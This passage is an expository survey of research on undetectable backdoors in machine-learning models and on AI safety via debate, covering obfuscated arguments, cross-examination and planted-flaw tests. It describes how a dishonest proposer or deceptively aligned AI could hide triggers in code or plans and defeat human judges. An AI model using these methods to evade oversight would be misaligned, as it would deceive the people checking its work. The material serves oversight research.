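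| The whole model, including its weights, and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer, trained by particular methods that use random features | Certain problems about lattices are hard, or, for another type of network, the planted clique problem is hard | Telling the backdoored model from an honestly trained one |

The lattice problems underlie much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. The planted clique problem is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

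For the backdoors covered by the outputs-only theorem, reading the model's code does not make it feasible to find an input on which the two models differ. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added mechanism from someone who reads the code. A critic with full access might therefore be able to show that a backdoor exists without being able to trigger it.

The full-access theorem also rules out a critic that can efficiently produce evidence that a judge accepts only for backdoored models, because the critic and judge together would be a test that distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones. In the outputs-only construction, even someone who has seen examples of triggered inputs cannot produce new ones, whereas anyone who has seen one triggered input for a full-access backdoor can activate that backdoor on other inputs.

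The full-access result covers only a narrow range of models. Quanta Magazine (2023) reported that mathematical rigour required the focus on relatively simple models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the theorem applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that the weights of a pre-trained model follow no known formula. Other researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend the result to wider classes of networks, including language models, but according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) their constructions remain far from practical. That paper studies a stronger property for deep networks, statistical undetectability under full access, which means that even a detector with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor.

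How hard a backdoor is to detect also depends on how the attacker plants it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker that can influence a model only through the labels of some training examples, so the model must learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule too, by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install the backdoor. Kaneko tested two rules that depended on a secret key, one easy to learn and one hard, on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together for the easy rule and stayed at chance for the hard one.

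Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it assumes the defender already has representative examples of triggers. It helps little against a proposer that writes a program itself, because such a proposer chooses the function directly instead of having a model learn it from labels.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes make a suspect model safe without knowing whether it contains a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

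They illustrate the principle with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. To add 58 and 67 modulo 100 with u = 31, the program computes 89 and 36, then adds them to get 25. The user asks it for 58 + 67 directly only when u is 0 or 67, so a backdoor at that sum rarely has any effect. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, and a majority vote over many values of u makes the final answer reliable.

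The 2024 paper applies this idea to machine learning models. It defines a corrected model as safe if it is essentially the same as one drawn from a "canonical" distribution. The defender defines this distribution without reference to the suspect model, so the attacker has no influence over the corrected model. The method requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the user can check with a few random examples. Its only security assumption is that the correct answers are close to some simple kind of function, which is an assumption about the world rather than the attacker.

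For example, the correct answers may be close to a linear function of n variables. The user queries the suspect model at two random points that lie on a line with the input of interest, extrapolates from the two answers to that input, repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median of the results. Each point on its own is a typical random input, so a backdoor that affects few inputs is unlikely to affect it. Training a new linear model would require at least on the order of n labelled examples, but this procedure requires none, and the number of queries does not grow with n. However, small errors in the suspect model can grow by a factor of about n. A similar procedure works for polynomials, with a larger loss of accuracy.

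Goldwasser and colleagues can also produce an entire clean model when the correct answers come from certain functions with a few dominant components, such as shallow decision trees. They use the suspect model only to find which components matter, then estimate the size of each from fresh data.

The assumptions are almost the reverse of those in the detection game:

| | Detecting the trigger when it arrives | Removing the backdoor without finding it |
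|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution and the correct answers | The attacker | Nature, from a known simple family |
| Who chooses the input | Chance | The attacker |
| What the defender sees of the function | Its full description | Its answers only |
| Examples with correct answers | None | Available in some of the results |
| What the defender must do | Determine whether this answer is the original's | Give an accurate answer that the attacker cannot influence |

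The defender can therefore cope with an input the attacker chooses if the attacker does not also choose the problem. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies inputs designed to fool a model. It likewise fixes the distribution and lets the attacker pick the inputs, and it finds a defence for every task of bounded VC dimension.

Other removal methods have more specific limits. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues proposes averaging a model's answers over small random changes to the input. This works if the correct answers vary smoothly and the trigger is a small enough change, but an attacker that knows how large the random changes will be can plan for them. Further training may also fail, since the same paper proves that any neural network has an equivalent version that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves unchanged. For language models, *Removing the NEEDLE in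 the Haystack* (2026) describes a practical way to remove a backdoor by editing the weights, but the user must already know the trigger.

A defence that does extra computation after receiving an input can also be stronger than any model fixed in advance. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove this in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* for a specially constructed task, under several cryptographic assumptions. The defender uses extra computation on the inputs it receives, roughly the square root of its training budget, and withstands attackers that would defeat every fixed model produced with the same training budget.

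A general method for removing backdoors is unlikely to be efficient. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers modifying a program so that it leaks nothing on any prompt but still gives the required outputs on a list of harmless prompts. Deciding whether a modification within a given size limit can do this has the form "there is a modification such that, for every prompt, nothing leaks". It is among the hardest problems of that form, and theorists believe these are harder than any problem in NP. The methods that avoid this difficulty assume something about the correct answers.

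### From functions to plans and research proposals

If a plan can include programs, the impossibility results also apply to it. The proposer can put the backdoor in software that the plan relies on and leave nothing wrong in the rest of the text. The theorems do not establish whether a backdoor can be undetectable in a plan written entirely in ordinary language.

The favourable results are harder to apply to a proposal such as a reservoir plan. Defence by retraining requires a known class of functions, a distribution of inputs and a great many outputs. Nobody has defined the class of possible reservoir plans or a distribution of the circumstances a plan might face. Even if someone did, a critic could not observe the reservoir's outcome in 200,000 cases.

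A proposer also chooses its own trigger. It might write a plan that fails only in the month of an election, or only if a certain official resigns. The Alignment Research Center, which developed the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, discusses a similar weakness in that analogy. A deceptively aligned AI system would behave well in training and badly once it detected that training was over, so its trigger would not be chosen at random. The Center suggests changing the game so that the attacker may choose any trigger that meets some condition that requires a lot of computation to check, or so that the defender sees the attacker's computation. In a debate, the judge could ask for the proposer's working notes, although a dishonest proposer might falsify them.

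There may also be no evidence of a plan's harm that a judge can check quickly. Suppose a proposed drug trial excludes patients who take a common heart medicine, and the drug is dangerous when combined with that medicine. The critic can see the exclusion and may suspect the reason for it. But demonstrating the danger would require giving patients both drugs, which the proposal avoids, so the judge can verify that the exclusion exists but not that it is harmful.

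Detecting a trigger when it arrives is still useful for plans that people carry out in reversible steps. If a plan for managing a reservoir calls for something odd during a drought, the operators can stop and ask why. Detection at that stage doesn't help when the harmful step is irreversible or looks normal at the time.

The result on decision trees suggests that judges should prefer plans written as explicit conditions. In a decision tree, an exception for one case in a trillion has to check about 40 bits, so it takes up visible space. But in ordinary language, a few words can single out a very rare case. Read's formula also suggests that an exception can be spread across parts that each look normal.

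Removing a backdoor without detecting it also has a rough counterpart in lawmaking. The legislators who overlooked the key phrases in Robert Moses's bills could have asked another lawyer to redraft each bill from its agreed purpose. The phrases would probably have disappeared without anyone noticing what they did. No theorem guarantees this, since a good statute doesn't have to resemble any simple function. Redrafting is also worthwhile only if it takes less work than starting afresh, and it may lose whatever was valuable in the original, which might be most of the content of a research proposal that only the proposer could have devised.

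## How a proposer can win when nobody can locate the flaw

According to Irving and colleagues, the critic in the original debate game needs to find a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments. In *Writeup*, a report on experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues say that the judge assumes an argument is correct if the critic cannot show a flaw in it.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and the critic has time to check ten. If nothing indicates where the error is, the critic can only pick steps at random, and it has a 1% chance of finding the error. It would need to check 500 steps to have an even chance. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, ten random checks would find an error about 65% of the time.

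Random checking therefore works if a false conclusion requires many false steps. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that the judge will accept if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose the proposer asserts that 66 of 99 papers meet this standard. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't, and a critic that checks ten of the 66 at random will find at least one of them about 96% of the time. But if the proposer asserts that only 50 of the 99 papers meet the standard, a single bad paper among them is enough to overturn the claim. Ten random checks would find that paper only 20% of the time, and the critic would have to read all 50 to be sure of finding it.

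### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano describe a kind of dishonest argument that exploits this weakness, and a kind of honest argument that a judge cannot tell apart from it:

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is wrong | The conclusion is right |
| Errors | A few wrong steps, which make the whole argument invalid | None, but a few would make it invalid |
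| Size | Too large for any simple search to be likely to find an error | Too large for a random search to find an error if there were one |
| What the opponent says | Each step has a small chance of being wrong | There are enough errors to defeat the argument, but I can't tell where |
| What the judge finds on checking a step | It is almost always correct | It is always correct |

The debater with the honest argument must also be unable to convince the judge that its opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. Otherwise, the opponent's failure to find a flaw would be evidence that the argument is sound, and the judge could tell it apart from a flawed argument. The honest debater may be unable to convince the judge because the opponent would not have found a flaw, because the debater doesn't know whether the opponent would have, or because it knows for a reason it can't explain,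 such as an intuition formed by working through many similar problems.

Obfuscated arguments are easy to construct in formal logic. To defend a false claim X, the proposer picks some unrelated statement B that nobody present can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. It then replaces X with two claims, "B implies X" and "if B implies X, then X". In logic, "B implies X" is false only when B is true and X is false, which gives these results:

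| | "B implies X" | "If B implies X, then X" |
|---|---|---|
| X is false, B is true | False | True |
| X is false, B is false | True | False |
| X is true | True | True |

One false claim has become one true claim and one false claim, and only someone who knows whether B is true can tell which is which. The proposer then splits both claims in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. The critic knows that X is false, so it knows that one of the 1,024 claims must be false, but it can only give each a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. The proposer knows no more than the critic about where the error is. Barnes and Christiano's example uses this splitting rule after a slightly different first step.

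A proposer arguing in ordinary language needs statements that sound relevant. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the proposer picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if everyone assumes it. After many repetitions, the proposer is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that it can easily defend a false conclusion.

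### The RSA-2048 debate

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The debate is over whether it has a prime factor smaller than itself. Both debaters know that it does, because a primality test shows that it is not prime, but neither knows the factors. Each side puts forward an argument and attacks the other's.

The honest debater reports that a primality test T classifies the number as composite, and proves that T is reliable:

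1. Lemma L is true.
2. If lemma L is true, T is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

The dishonest debater picks a number X such that, as far as anyone present can tell, a factor is equally likely to be below it or above it. It then argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater can reply only that at least one of these two statements is false, because the primality test shows that the number has factors. The debater does not know which statement to challenge. If it could always tell, it could find a factor by repeated halving, and nobody knows a feasible way to factor a number of this size.

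The dishonest debater can make the same reply, saying that the proof that T is reliable contains a mistake but that it doesn't know whether the mistake is in the lemma or in the inference from it. If the debaters break their steps into smaller ones, both arguments lead to statements that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. The honest debater's statements are always true, and the dishonest debater's are false only in the rare case that the debate reaches a factor. According to Barnes and Christiano, their debate rules could distinguish the two arguments only by checking enough of the honest one to establish that it contains no errors.

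They don't think this example would be a problem in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might convince the judge that finding an error in the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. The judge would then treat the dishonest debater's failure to find an error as evidence for the proof, and give no weight to the honest debater's failure to find a factor. The judge could also refuse to hear arguments of the dishonest type. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes added that the proof of the primality test is not very long, so a judge with enough time could check all of it.

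The honest debater also struggles only because the rules make it choose a faulty step. As with the number 91, it can prove that the dishonest argument contains an error without locating one, and a rule that accepted such proofs would let it win immediately. Such a rule would not help if the evidence that the conclusion is false is itself long or hard to explain. An opponent's failure to find an error in the honest argument is also weaker evidence that it is correct when the argument is long, since, as Barnes and Christiano note, mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

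### Experiments with physics questions

The idea that debaters might be unable to compute the best moves predates 2020. That year, Barnes and Christiano added that people could often create this situation in ordinary debates, in ways that looked like honest play.

They and their colleagues had been using people in place of AI debaters. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters were researchers and contractors who understood the physics. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The judges knew less physics, and many were online workers. In 2020, the researchers accepted judges who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test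 correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably even with capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater could evade questions and change the subject. The researchers therefore had each debater support its position with two to four short claims, and the opponent raised objections. The debate then continued on one disputed claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

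This made it harder to evade questions, but some arguments were too complicated for either debater to analyze. In one debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and its water would go further. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but could not say which step was at fault. A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing overall, but the researchers wanted judges to settle one small claim, because they doubted that judges could weigh two whole arguments in fields they did not understand.

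Barnes and Christiano then deliberately wrote obfuscated arguments for questions about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each argument was a tree of sub-questions, with an honest and a dishonest answer to each. The dishonest answers to a question's sub-questions were together meant to imply the dishonest answer to that question. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without examining every sub-question.

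They also drew partial trees for honest arguments. These were large too, with around 30 sub-questions in trees that were less than half complete. In an honest argument about three icebergs, only one branch had reached its end after more than 20 sub-questions. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had examined one particular sub-question, because its author had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it.

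At the ends of the branches, where the judge has to decide, the debaters' probability estimates were very close. The largest disagreement was between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Small differences matter because the errors accumulate. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each is 96% likely to be right, the whole argument has only a 29% chance of being right. At 99% per step, the chance is 74%. An opponent can therefore concede that each step is very likely correct and still claim that the conclusion is probably wrong.

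The honest debater could tell the judge that the dishonest argument looks suspicious, but an expert who has learned to recognise bad approaches by solving many problems may be unable to justify that suspicion to a judge. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might notice that an argument about forces was fishy, because arguments about energy are usually simpler. In quantum physics, she said, she would have no idea which ways of arguing were reasonable.

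Barnes and Christiano concluded that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. But the evidence is a handful of examples, mostly made by people who were looking for them. A reader who asked in the comments on their post whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can construct such arguments, and that other people need not be convinced by the examples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more confident. They point out that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and suggest that debates may tend towards it in some settings. The Bernoulli debate supports this, since nobody set out to construct an obfuscated argument there, but it is a single case, and one person played both sides. None of this provides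 an estimate of how often trained AI debaters would use such arguments or win with them.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It still treats obfuscated arguments as a serious problem, and calls them the main way debate could fail to give the answers that a fully expanded debate would give.

### What polynomial-time debaters can establish

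The class MA, which limits what bounded debaters can establish, is named after Merlin, who supplies a proof, and Arthur, who checks it. A yes-or-no problem belongs to MA if there is a polynomial-time checker V, which may toss coins, such that for every question x:

- if the answer is yes, there is a written proof w of polynomial length that V accepts with probability at least 2/3;
- if the answer is no, V accepts any w with probability at most 1/3.

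Running V many times and taking the majority result makes errors as rare as one likes. NP is the special case in which V uses no randomness and makes no errors.

If both debaters and the judge run in polynomial time, debate cannot settle more than a checker with about as much computing power as the debaters could settle from a written proof, without a live opponent. Suppose the honest critic is a known program that defeats, with high probability, every polynomial-time proposer that defends a false claim. The written proof w can then be a proposer's program, which the checker runs against the critic's program before applying the judge's procedure to the result. The honest proposer's program will win if the claim is true, and every program will probably lose if it is false. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves a related result in another formal setting, namely that a debate in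 which the honest opponent is efficient reduces to an argument by a single prover, with the same guarantees.

The team's later rules had extended debate between unlimited debaters from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Debate limited to MA can still be useful, because that limit depends on the debaters' computing power and not on the judge's. Barnes and Christiano think debate may let people rely on arguments too large for an unaided human to understand, but those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

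They also think the limit matters for ordinary expertise. An expert can be justified in being 90% confident of an answer without being able to write an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson who could check every step. For example, an AI system might rely on a rule of thumb because it worked well on its training data. To defend the rule in a debate, the system could state how well it did on each half of the data and invite the critic to challenge one of the figures. But an efficient learner does not remember its performance on every example, so if the overall claim is exaggerated, neither debater knows which figure is wrong.

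### Writing out the whole argument

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that each debater begin by writing out its full argument in language the judge can understand. The opponent could then read all of it and quote short passages to show a contradiction or an unsupported statement. If the opponent called a passage unsupported, the debater who wrote it would have to quote the sentences that support it.

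The reply was that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But it is limited to arguments that the debaters have time to write down, so it can't solve problems outside MA.

This suggestion solves the problem for the 1,000-step argument if the critic has time to check every step. The critic can then show the judge the bad one, so the judge still examines only one step. The full version of the dishonest RSA-2048 argument, however, would have to rule out every possible factor separately. Nobody could write that down, and the dishonest debater would lose for failing to do so.

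The critic can already read the whole text of a program with a backdoor, but this does not help it find the trigger. The rule would have to require the proposer to write out an argument that the program is safe. Consider again the two programs that compare a pseudorandom generator's output with a stored value. If the value came from a secret input, the argument must contain a false step, and the critic can find it by reading. If the value is random, there may be no short proof of safety either, and the rule would then reject both programs. For ordinary software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. They regard this as a significant sacrifice, and later debate rules are meant to avoid it.

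### Flaws the proposer knows about and flaws nobody can place

In the debate about prime numbers between 0 and 15, the proposer could have known every true count and falsified one of them. Barnes and colleagues describe a similar counting game in which the proposer doesn't know where its error is. Both debaters know the correct total for a long interval. They can count exactly within short intervals, but they can only estimate the counts for intervals of intermediate length.

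Suppose the proposer claims a total that is 8 too high. It estimates the count for each half of the interval, then adjusts both estimates by the same amount so that they add up to its false total. On average, the claimed count for each half is 4 too high. The critic has only the same estimates, so it picks a half at random, and the proposer repeats the procedure on that half. The average error halves each round, so after ten rounds it is 8/1,024. If the estimates are good, the proposer's count for the remaining part is then probably correct. If that part is short enough for the debaters to count, the critic counts it, finds no error and loses.

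A critic that has to guess is in the same position in both games. The RSA-2048 debate could also be of either kind. If the dishonest debater had made the number by multiplying two primes, it would know which of its two statements was false, but the judge would see the same debate.

A proposer that knows where the flaw is can steer the debate away from it. In the 2019 experiments, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which disputed claim to pursue, as a severe test of the rules. A proposer that knows a backdoor's trigger can also use the backdoor later. A proposer with an obfuscated argument can do neither, because it doesn't know where the flaw is, but people who believe the argument may still make a disastrous decision.

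When the proposer knows the flaw, its notes or internal activations may contain the trigger or the trigger's location, and a critic that could read them would have a witness to show the judge. In an obfuscated argument, the proposer doesn't know where the flaw is either, so reading its notes or activations wouldn't give the critic a witness.

### Cross-examining the proposer

A critic can also question the proposer, but a dishonest proposer can adapt its answers to how the debate has gone. To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination, in which the critic questions a copy of the proposer saved just after it made a particular statement, so the copy does not know what happened later. The critic can ask the same question several times, for example ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. In debates between people, the researchers approximated this by going back to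 an earlier point in the debate, and they proposed using a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

The method is meant to deal with ambiguity. In one debate, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. The debater could say it meant the ice alone if the critic disputed that the displacement increases, and both if the critic disputed that the water spills over. With this method, the critic can ask a saved copy of the debater which it meant, and the copy has no information about which meaning will be convenient. If it answers that it meant the ice alone, the critic can argue that the total displacement need not increase. If it answers that it meant both, the critic can point out that the air escapes rather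 than sinks. If its answers vary, the critic can show the judge the contradiction.

Cross-examination works when the proposer needs different answers at different points, but a proposer with a backdoor needs only one answer, that there is no trigger. Every copy of the proposer can say this, so the critic will not find a contradiction. The critic may do better by asking what each suspicious part of the program is for, since the proposer then has to invent purposes that fit together and match the code. But a careful proposer can prepare a consistent story before it submits the program, and if a stored value looks random, both honest and dishonest proposers can say they chose it at random.

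Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of one model and that each knows everything the other knows. This assumption may not hold for a backdoor. If the proposer chose a secret key at random while writing the program, a critic with the same weights would not know the key unless it could also see the proposer's activations or notes. With that access, the critic might be able to show the judge the trigger without asking any questions.

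Questioning is even less useful against an obfuscated argument. It lets the critic establish what each step means, so the proposer can't hide an error behind an ambiguous word. But the critic still has to find the false step among many clear ones, and the proposer can't identify it either. The proof that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP assumes that the critic has unlimited computing power and can find the false step once the proposer has committed to definite answers.

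The rules Barnes and Christiano used in 2020 already included cross-examination, and they deducted a small part of a debater's score each time it chose which claim to pursue. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest critic that knows where the mistake is can accept these deductions because it will recover the points when it reaches the mistake. A critic that cannot locate the mistake loses the same points and usually reaches a correct step.

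## How a critic can demonstrate that it could not find a backdoor

A critic that searches a program and finds nothing normally loses the debate, because the judge takes the failed search as a sign that the program is sound. The critic can dispute that inference with the following argument:

1. The critic searched the program and found no backdoor.
2. If the program contained a backdoor, the search would probably still have found nothing.
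3. The critic can show the judge that this is so.
4. The failed search is therefore little evidence that the program is safe.

The conclusion does not mean that the program has a backdoor, and it leaves open whether the judge should reject the program on this ground.

This section reconstructs the argument from parts that appeared separately. In 2018, Irving and colleagues recommended rewarding a debater that admits ignorance and justifies it. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the same issue from the other side, writing that an honest argument is hard to tell from an obfuscated one only if the honest debater cannot convince the judge that its opponent would have found any flaw in its argument. They credit Irving and others with noticing years earlier that good play can be computationally infeasible, but the document they link to is private. A reader of their post then suggested that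 the honest debater open a second debate about whether its opponent's argument is the kind whose flaw an equally competent expert could not find. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the reasons for suspecting such an argument may be hard to justify to a judge.

### How much a failed search tells the judge

Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the critic finds a backdoor when there is one. If the judge checks every witness, the critic can never produce a valid one for a sound program, so the search of a sound program always fails. The search of a program with a backdoor fails with probability 1 − d. Bayes' rule then gives

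odds of a backdoor after a failed search = odds before the search × (1 − d).

For example, suppose the judge thought before the search that the program had a 10% chance of containing a backdoor:

| Detection rate | Chance of a backdoor after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 14% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The conclusion therefore follows from the premises. If the detection rate is low, the judge should end up about as worried as before. The hard part is showing that the rate is low.

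### Planted-flaw tests

In a planted-flaw test, a tester puts backdoors into programs similar to the proposer's and mixes them with clean programs so that the critic does not know which ones to suspect. The critic searches each program for as long as it searched the proposer's. The tester counts a backdoor as found only if the critic produces a witness.

Suppose a critic with detection rate d misses all of 20 planted backdoors. The probability of this is (1 − d)²⁰, which falls to 5% when d is about 14%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that d is below about 14%. A proposer that wants the critic's failed search to count in its favour needs evidence that d is high. If the critic finds every backdoor in k tests, the tester can rule out, with the same confidence, any rate for which dᵏ is less than 5%. Ruling out every rate up to 99% takes at least 299 tests.

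| Backdoors found | What the test shows with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | Detection rate below 14% |
| 1 of 20 | Detection rate below 22% |
| 3 of 20 | Detection rate below 34% |
| 20 of 20 | Detection rate above 86% |
| 59 of 59 | Detection rate above 95% |
| 299 of 299 | Detection rate above 99% |

If the critic misses one backdoor, it takes 473 tests to show that it finds more than 99% of backdoors. At ten hours per search, 20 tests take 200 hours and 299 take almost 3,000.

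The critic would also need 299 tests to show a rate below 1%, but it can use fewer because any rate below 14% already makes the failed search nearly worthless. The proposer needs the stricter bound, since showing only that the rate is above 86% would leave the judge with up to 14 times as much risk as showing that it is above 99%.

All these figures depend on how long the critic searches, so a critic's claim that it could not have found a backdoor always assumes a particular amount of effort. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people will have to set a budget for checking each action of an AI system, and that this budget determines how subtle a problem they can catch. In the author's view, people could probably see through any dangerous action by an early transformative AI system if they spent the whole project's budget on checking it, but they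 will spend far less.

A tester can measure how much effort matters by repeating the test with more time. If the critic finds none of 20 backdoors in ten hours each but finds 15 in 100 hours each, the judge knows that a longer search would be informative. If it finds none in either test, the backdoors may be of a kind that no feasible search would reveal. A similar distinction appears in a discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. On tasks such as finding the best example of something, a debater's answer often improves gradually with more work, so one can settle the matter by giving each side more resources in turn and seeing whether the result changes. But in factoring, getting from nothing to a factor takes far more work.

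### Reductions

The critic can also offer a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who could find the backdoor could also solve another problem that experts believe is infeasible. In the RSA-2048 debate, for example, Barnes and Christiano point out that a debater who could reliably tell which half of the dishonest argument was false could factor the number.

A program might store the number RSA-2048 and open the system to anyone who enters a divisor of it other than 1 and itself. The critic could show the judge the line of code that checks the input and say that finding the trigger would let the critic factor RSA-2048. The judge can confirm this by reading that line.

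But a critic that cannot factor the stored number can still use a primality test to show that the number has a factor. This proves that the program has a trigger, so the critic doesn't need to argue that it could not find one. It needs that argument when it cannot tell whether a trigger exists, as with the program that compares a pseudorandom generator's output with a stored 256-bit value. The critic can then point out that telling whether that program has a trigger would break the generator.

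A reduction applies to every efficient searcher, so the judge does not have to trust that this critic tried. It still has several weaknesses:

- Nobody has proved that the other problem is infeasible.
- The particular instance may be easy. A proposer might have chosen its secret carelessly, or left it in its notes.
- The critic must identify a part of the program to which the proof applies. If the harmful behaviour depends on a dozen ordinary-looking functions that interact badly, there may be no known hard problem to point to.

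The Alignment Research Center's theorem on circuits is also a reduction, because a defender that could recognise the trigger could break a cryptographic tool. However, the theorem concerns what an attacker could build, so a critic that cites it shows only that some programs of this size hide undetectable backdoors. That is true whichever program the proposer submits. To show anything about the submitted program, the critic has to show that it contains a suitable place to hide a backdoor.

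### Records of past searches

A judge might instead look at how well the critic, or others like it, did on real programs in the past. The backdoors in those programs came from real proposers rather than a tester, but nobody knows how many there were. Suppose 40 of the programs that a critic examined contained one backdoor each. The critic found ten, another ten were discovered later when somebody used them, and 20 remain undiscovered. The judge would calculate from the 20 known backdoors that the critic found 50%, although it actually found 25%.

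This bias works against a critic that claims inability, so a low rate in the record is good evidence for the critic's claim, but a high rate is poor evidence for the proposer's. A record also takes years to build, and it may be of little use in judging a new kind of proposer.

The belief that factoring is infeasible also rests largely on failed searches for a fast method. These failures are unusually convincing because many capable people have looked, and anyone who found such a method would have had good reasons to use or publish it. A critic that benefits from appearing unable to find a backdoor has no such reason to reveal one.

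| | Planted-flaw test | Reduction | Record of past searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose inability it shows | This critic's, at this budget | Every efficient searcher's | Past searchers' |
| What it assumes about the flaw | The planted flaws resemble the real one | The flaw depends on the hard problem | Past flaws resemble the real one |
| Other main assumption | The critic tried | The problem really is hard | The searchers tried, and most missed flaws came to light |
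| Works without a recognisable hard problem | Yes | No | Yes |

### Proving that a game will take too long

In an example from the 2018 paper, a debater can demonstrate its ignorance, and nobody has to trust that it is acting in good faith. The debaters play out a board game for 100 moves. If the debater that claims ignorance can delay its loss for that long, Irving and colleagues say, it has proved that the result depends on lines of play too deep for the debate.

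Irving and colleagues use two small game trees to show that the existence of deep lines is not enough. One player, Max, wants the final number to be high, and the other, Min, wants it to be low. The question is whether the result under best play is at most 4. Some lines of play last three moves, but the debate allows only two.

- In one tree, Min can always steer the game to a 4 or a 2 within two moves. The longer lines make no difference, so Max cannot justify a claim of ignorance.
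- In the other tree, Max has an opening move after which Min must either accept a 10 or enter a line that is too deep for the debate. Min therefore cannot show within two moves that the result is at most 4. The true result is 5.

Go itself has very long lines of play that hardly matter. Professional games very rarely last more than 400 moves, although mathematicians have constructed artificial games that last more than 10⁴⁷ moves.

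The same distinction applies to programs. A program might contain a block of scrambled data that nobody in the debate can decode. The critic's inability to decode the data supports its objection if the program compares passwords with the data, but not if the program only displays the data as a background picture. A critic that claims it cannot analyse part of a program should therefore have to show that this part could make the program behave harmfully.

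The board game is also a harder test of a claim of ignorance than a planted-flaw test is. A debater has to play well to hold out for 100 moves against an opponent that is trying to win, but missing 20 planted backdoors takes no skill. The game supports the claim only if the opponent is strong, because a weak opponent may fail to win a position that a better player would have won in 30 moves.

Irving and colleagues also point out that people would notice if debaters admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless. People might not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater should admit ignorance but its opponent cannot win by pointing this out. A critic is in that opponent's position when the proposer vouches for a program that cannot be checked.

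### Testing the proposer with planted answers

The critic can also turn the test round and examine whether the proposer is able to know what it claims. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, by the team behind doubly-efficient debate, proposes this as a possible answer to obfuscated arguments. In the factoring example, the proposer claims that none of many intervals contains a factor of a number, and the critic cannot tell which claim is false. The modified debate goes as follows:

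1. The proposer writes out its argument, including its answers to all the sub-questions.
2. The critic may point to a step that it says is wrong, as in an ordinary debate.
3. Alternatively, the critic may write a new sub-question of the same kind, to which it secretly knows the answer. The researchers call this a trapdoor question. For factoring, the critic multiplies two primes of its own and asks about the factors of the result.
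4. The critic puts the question to a fresh copy of the proposer that has not seen the debate.
5. If the copy answers correctly, the critic must return to the original argument and choose a step to dispute. If it does not, the critic may continue the debate on the new question, where it knows exactly which answer is false.

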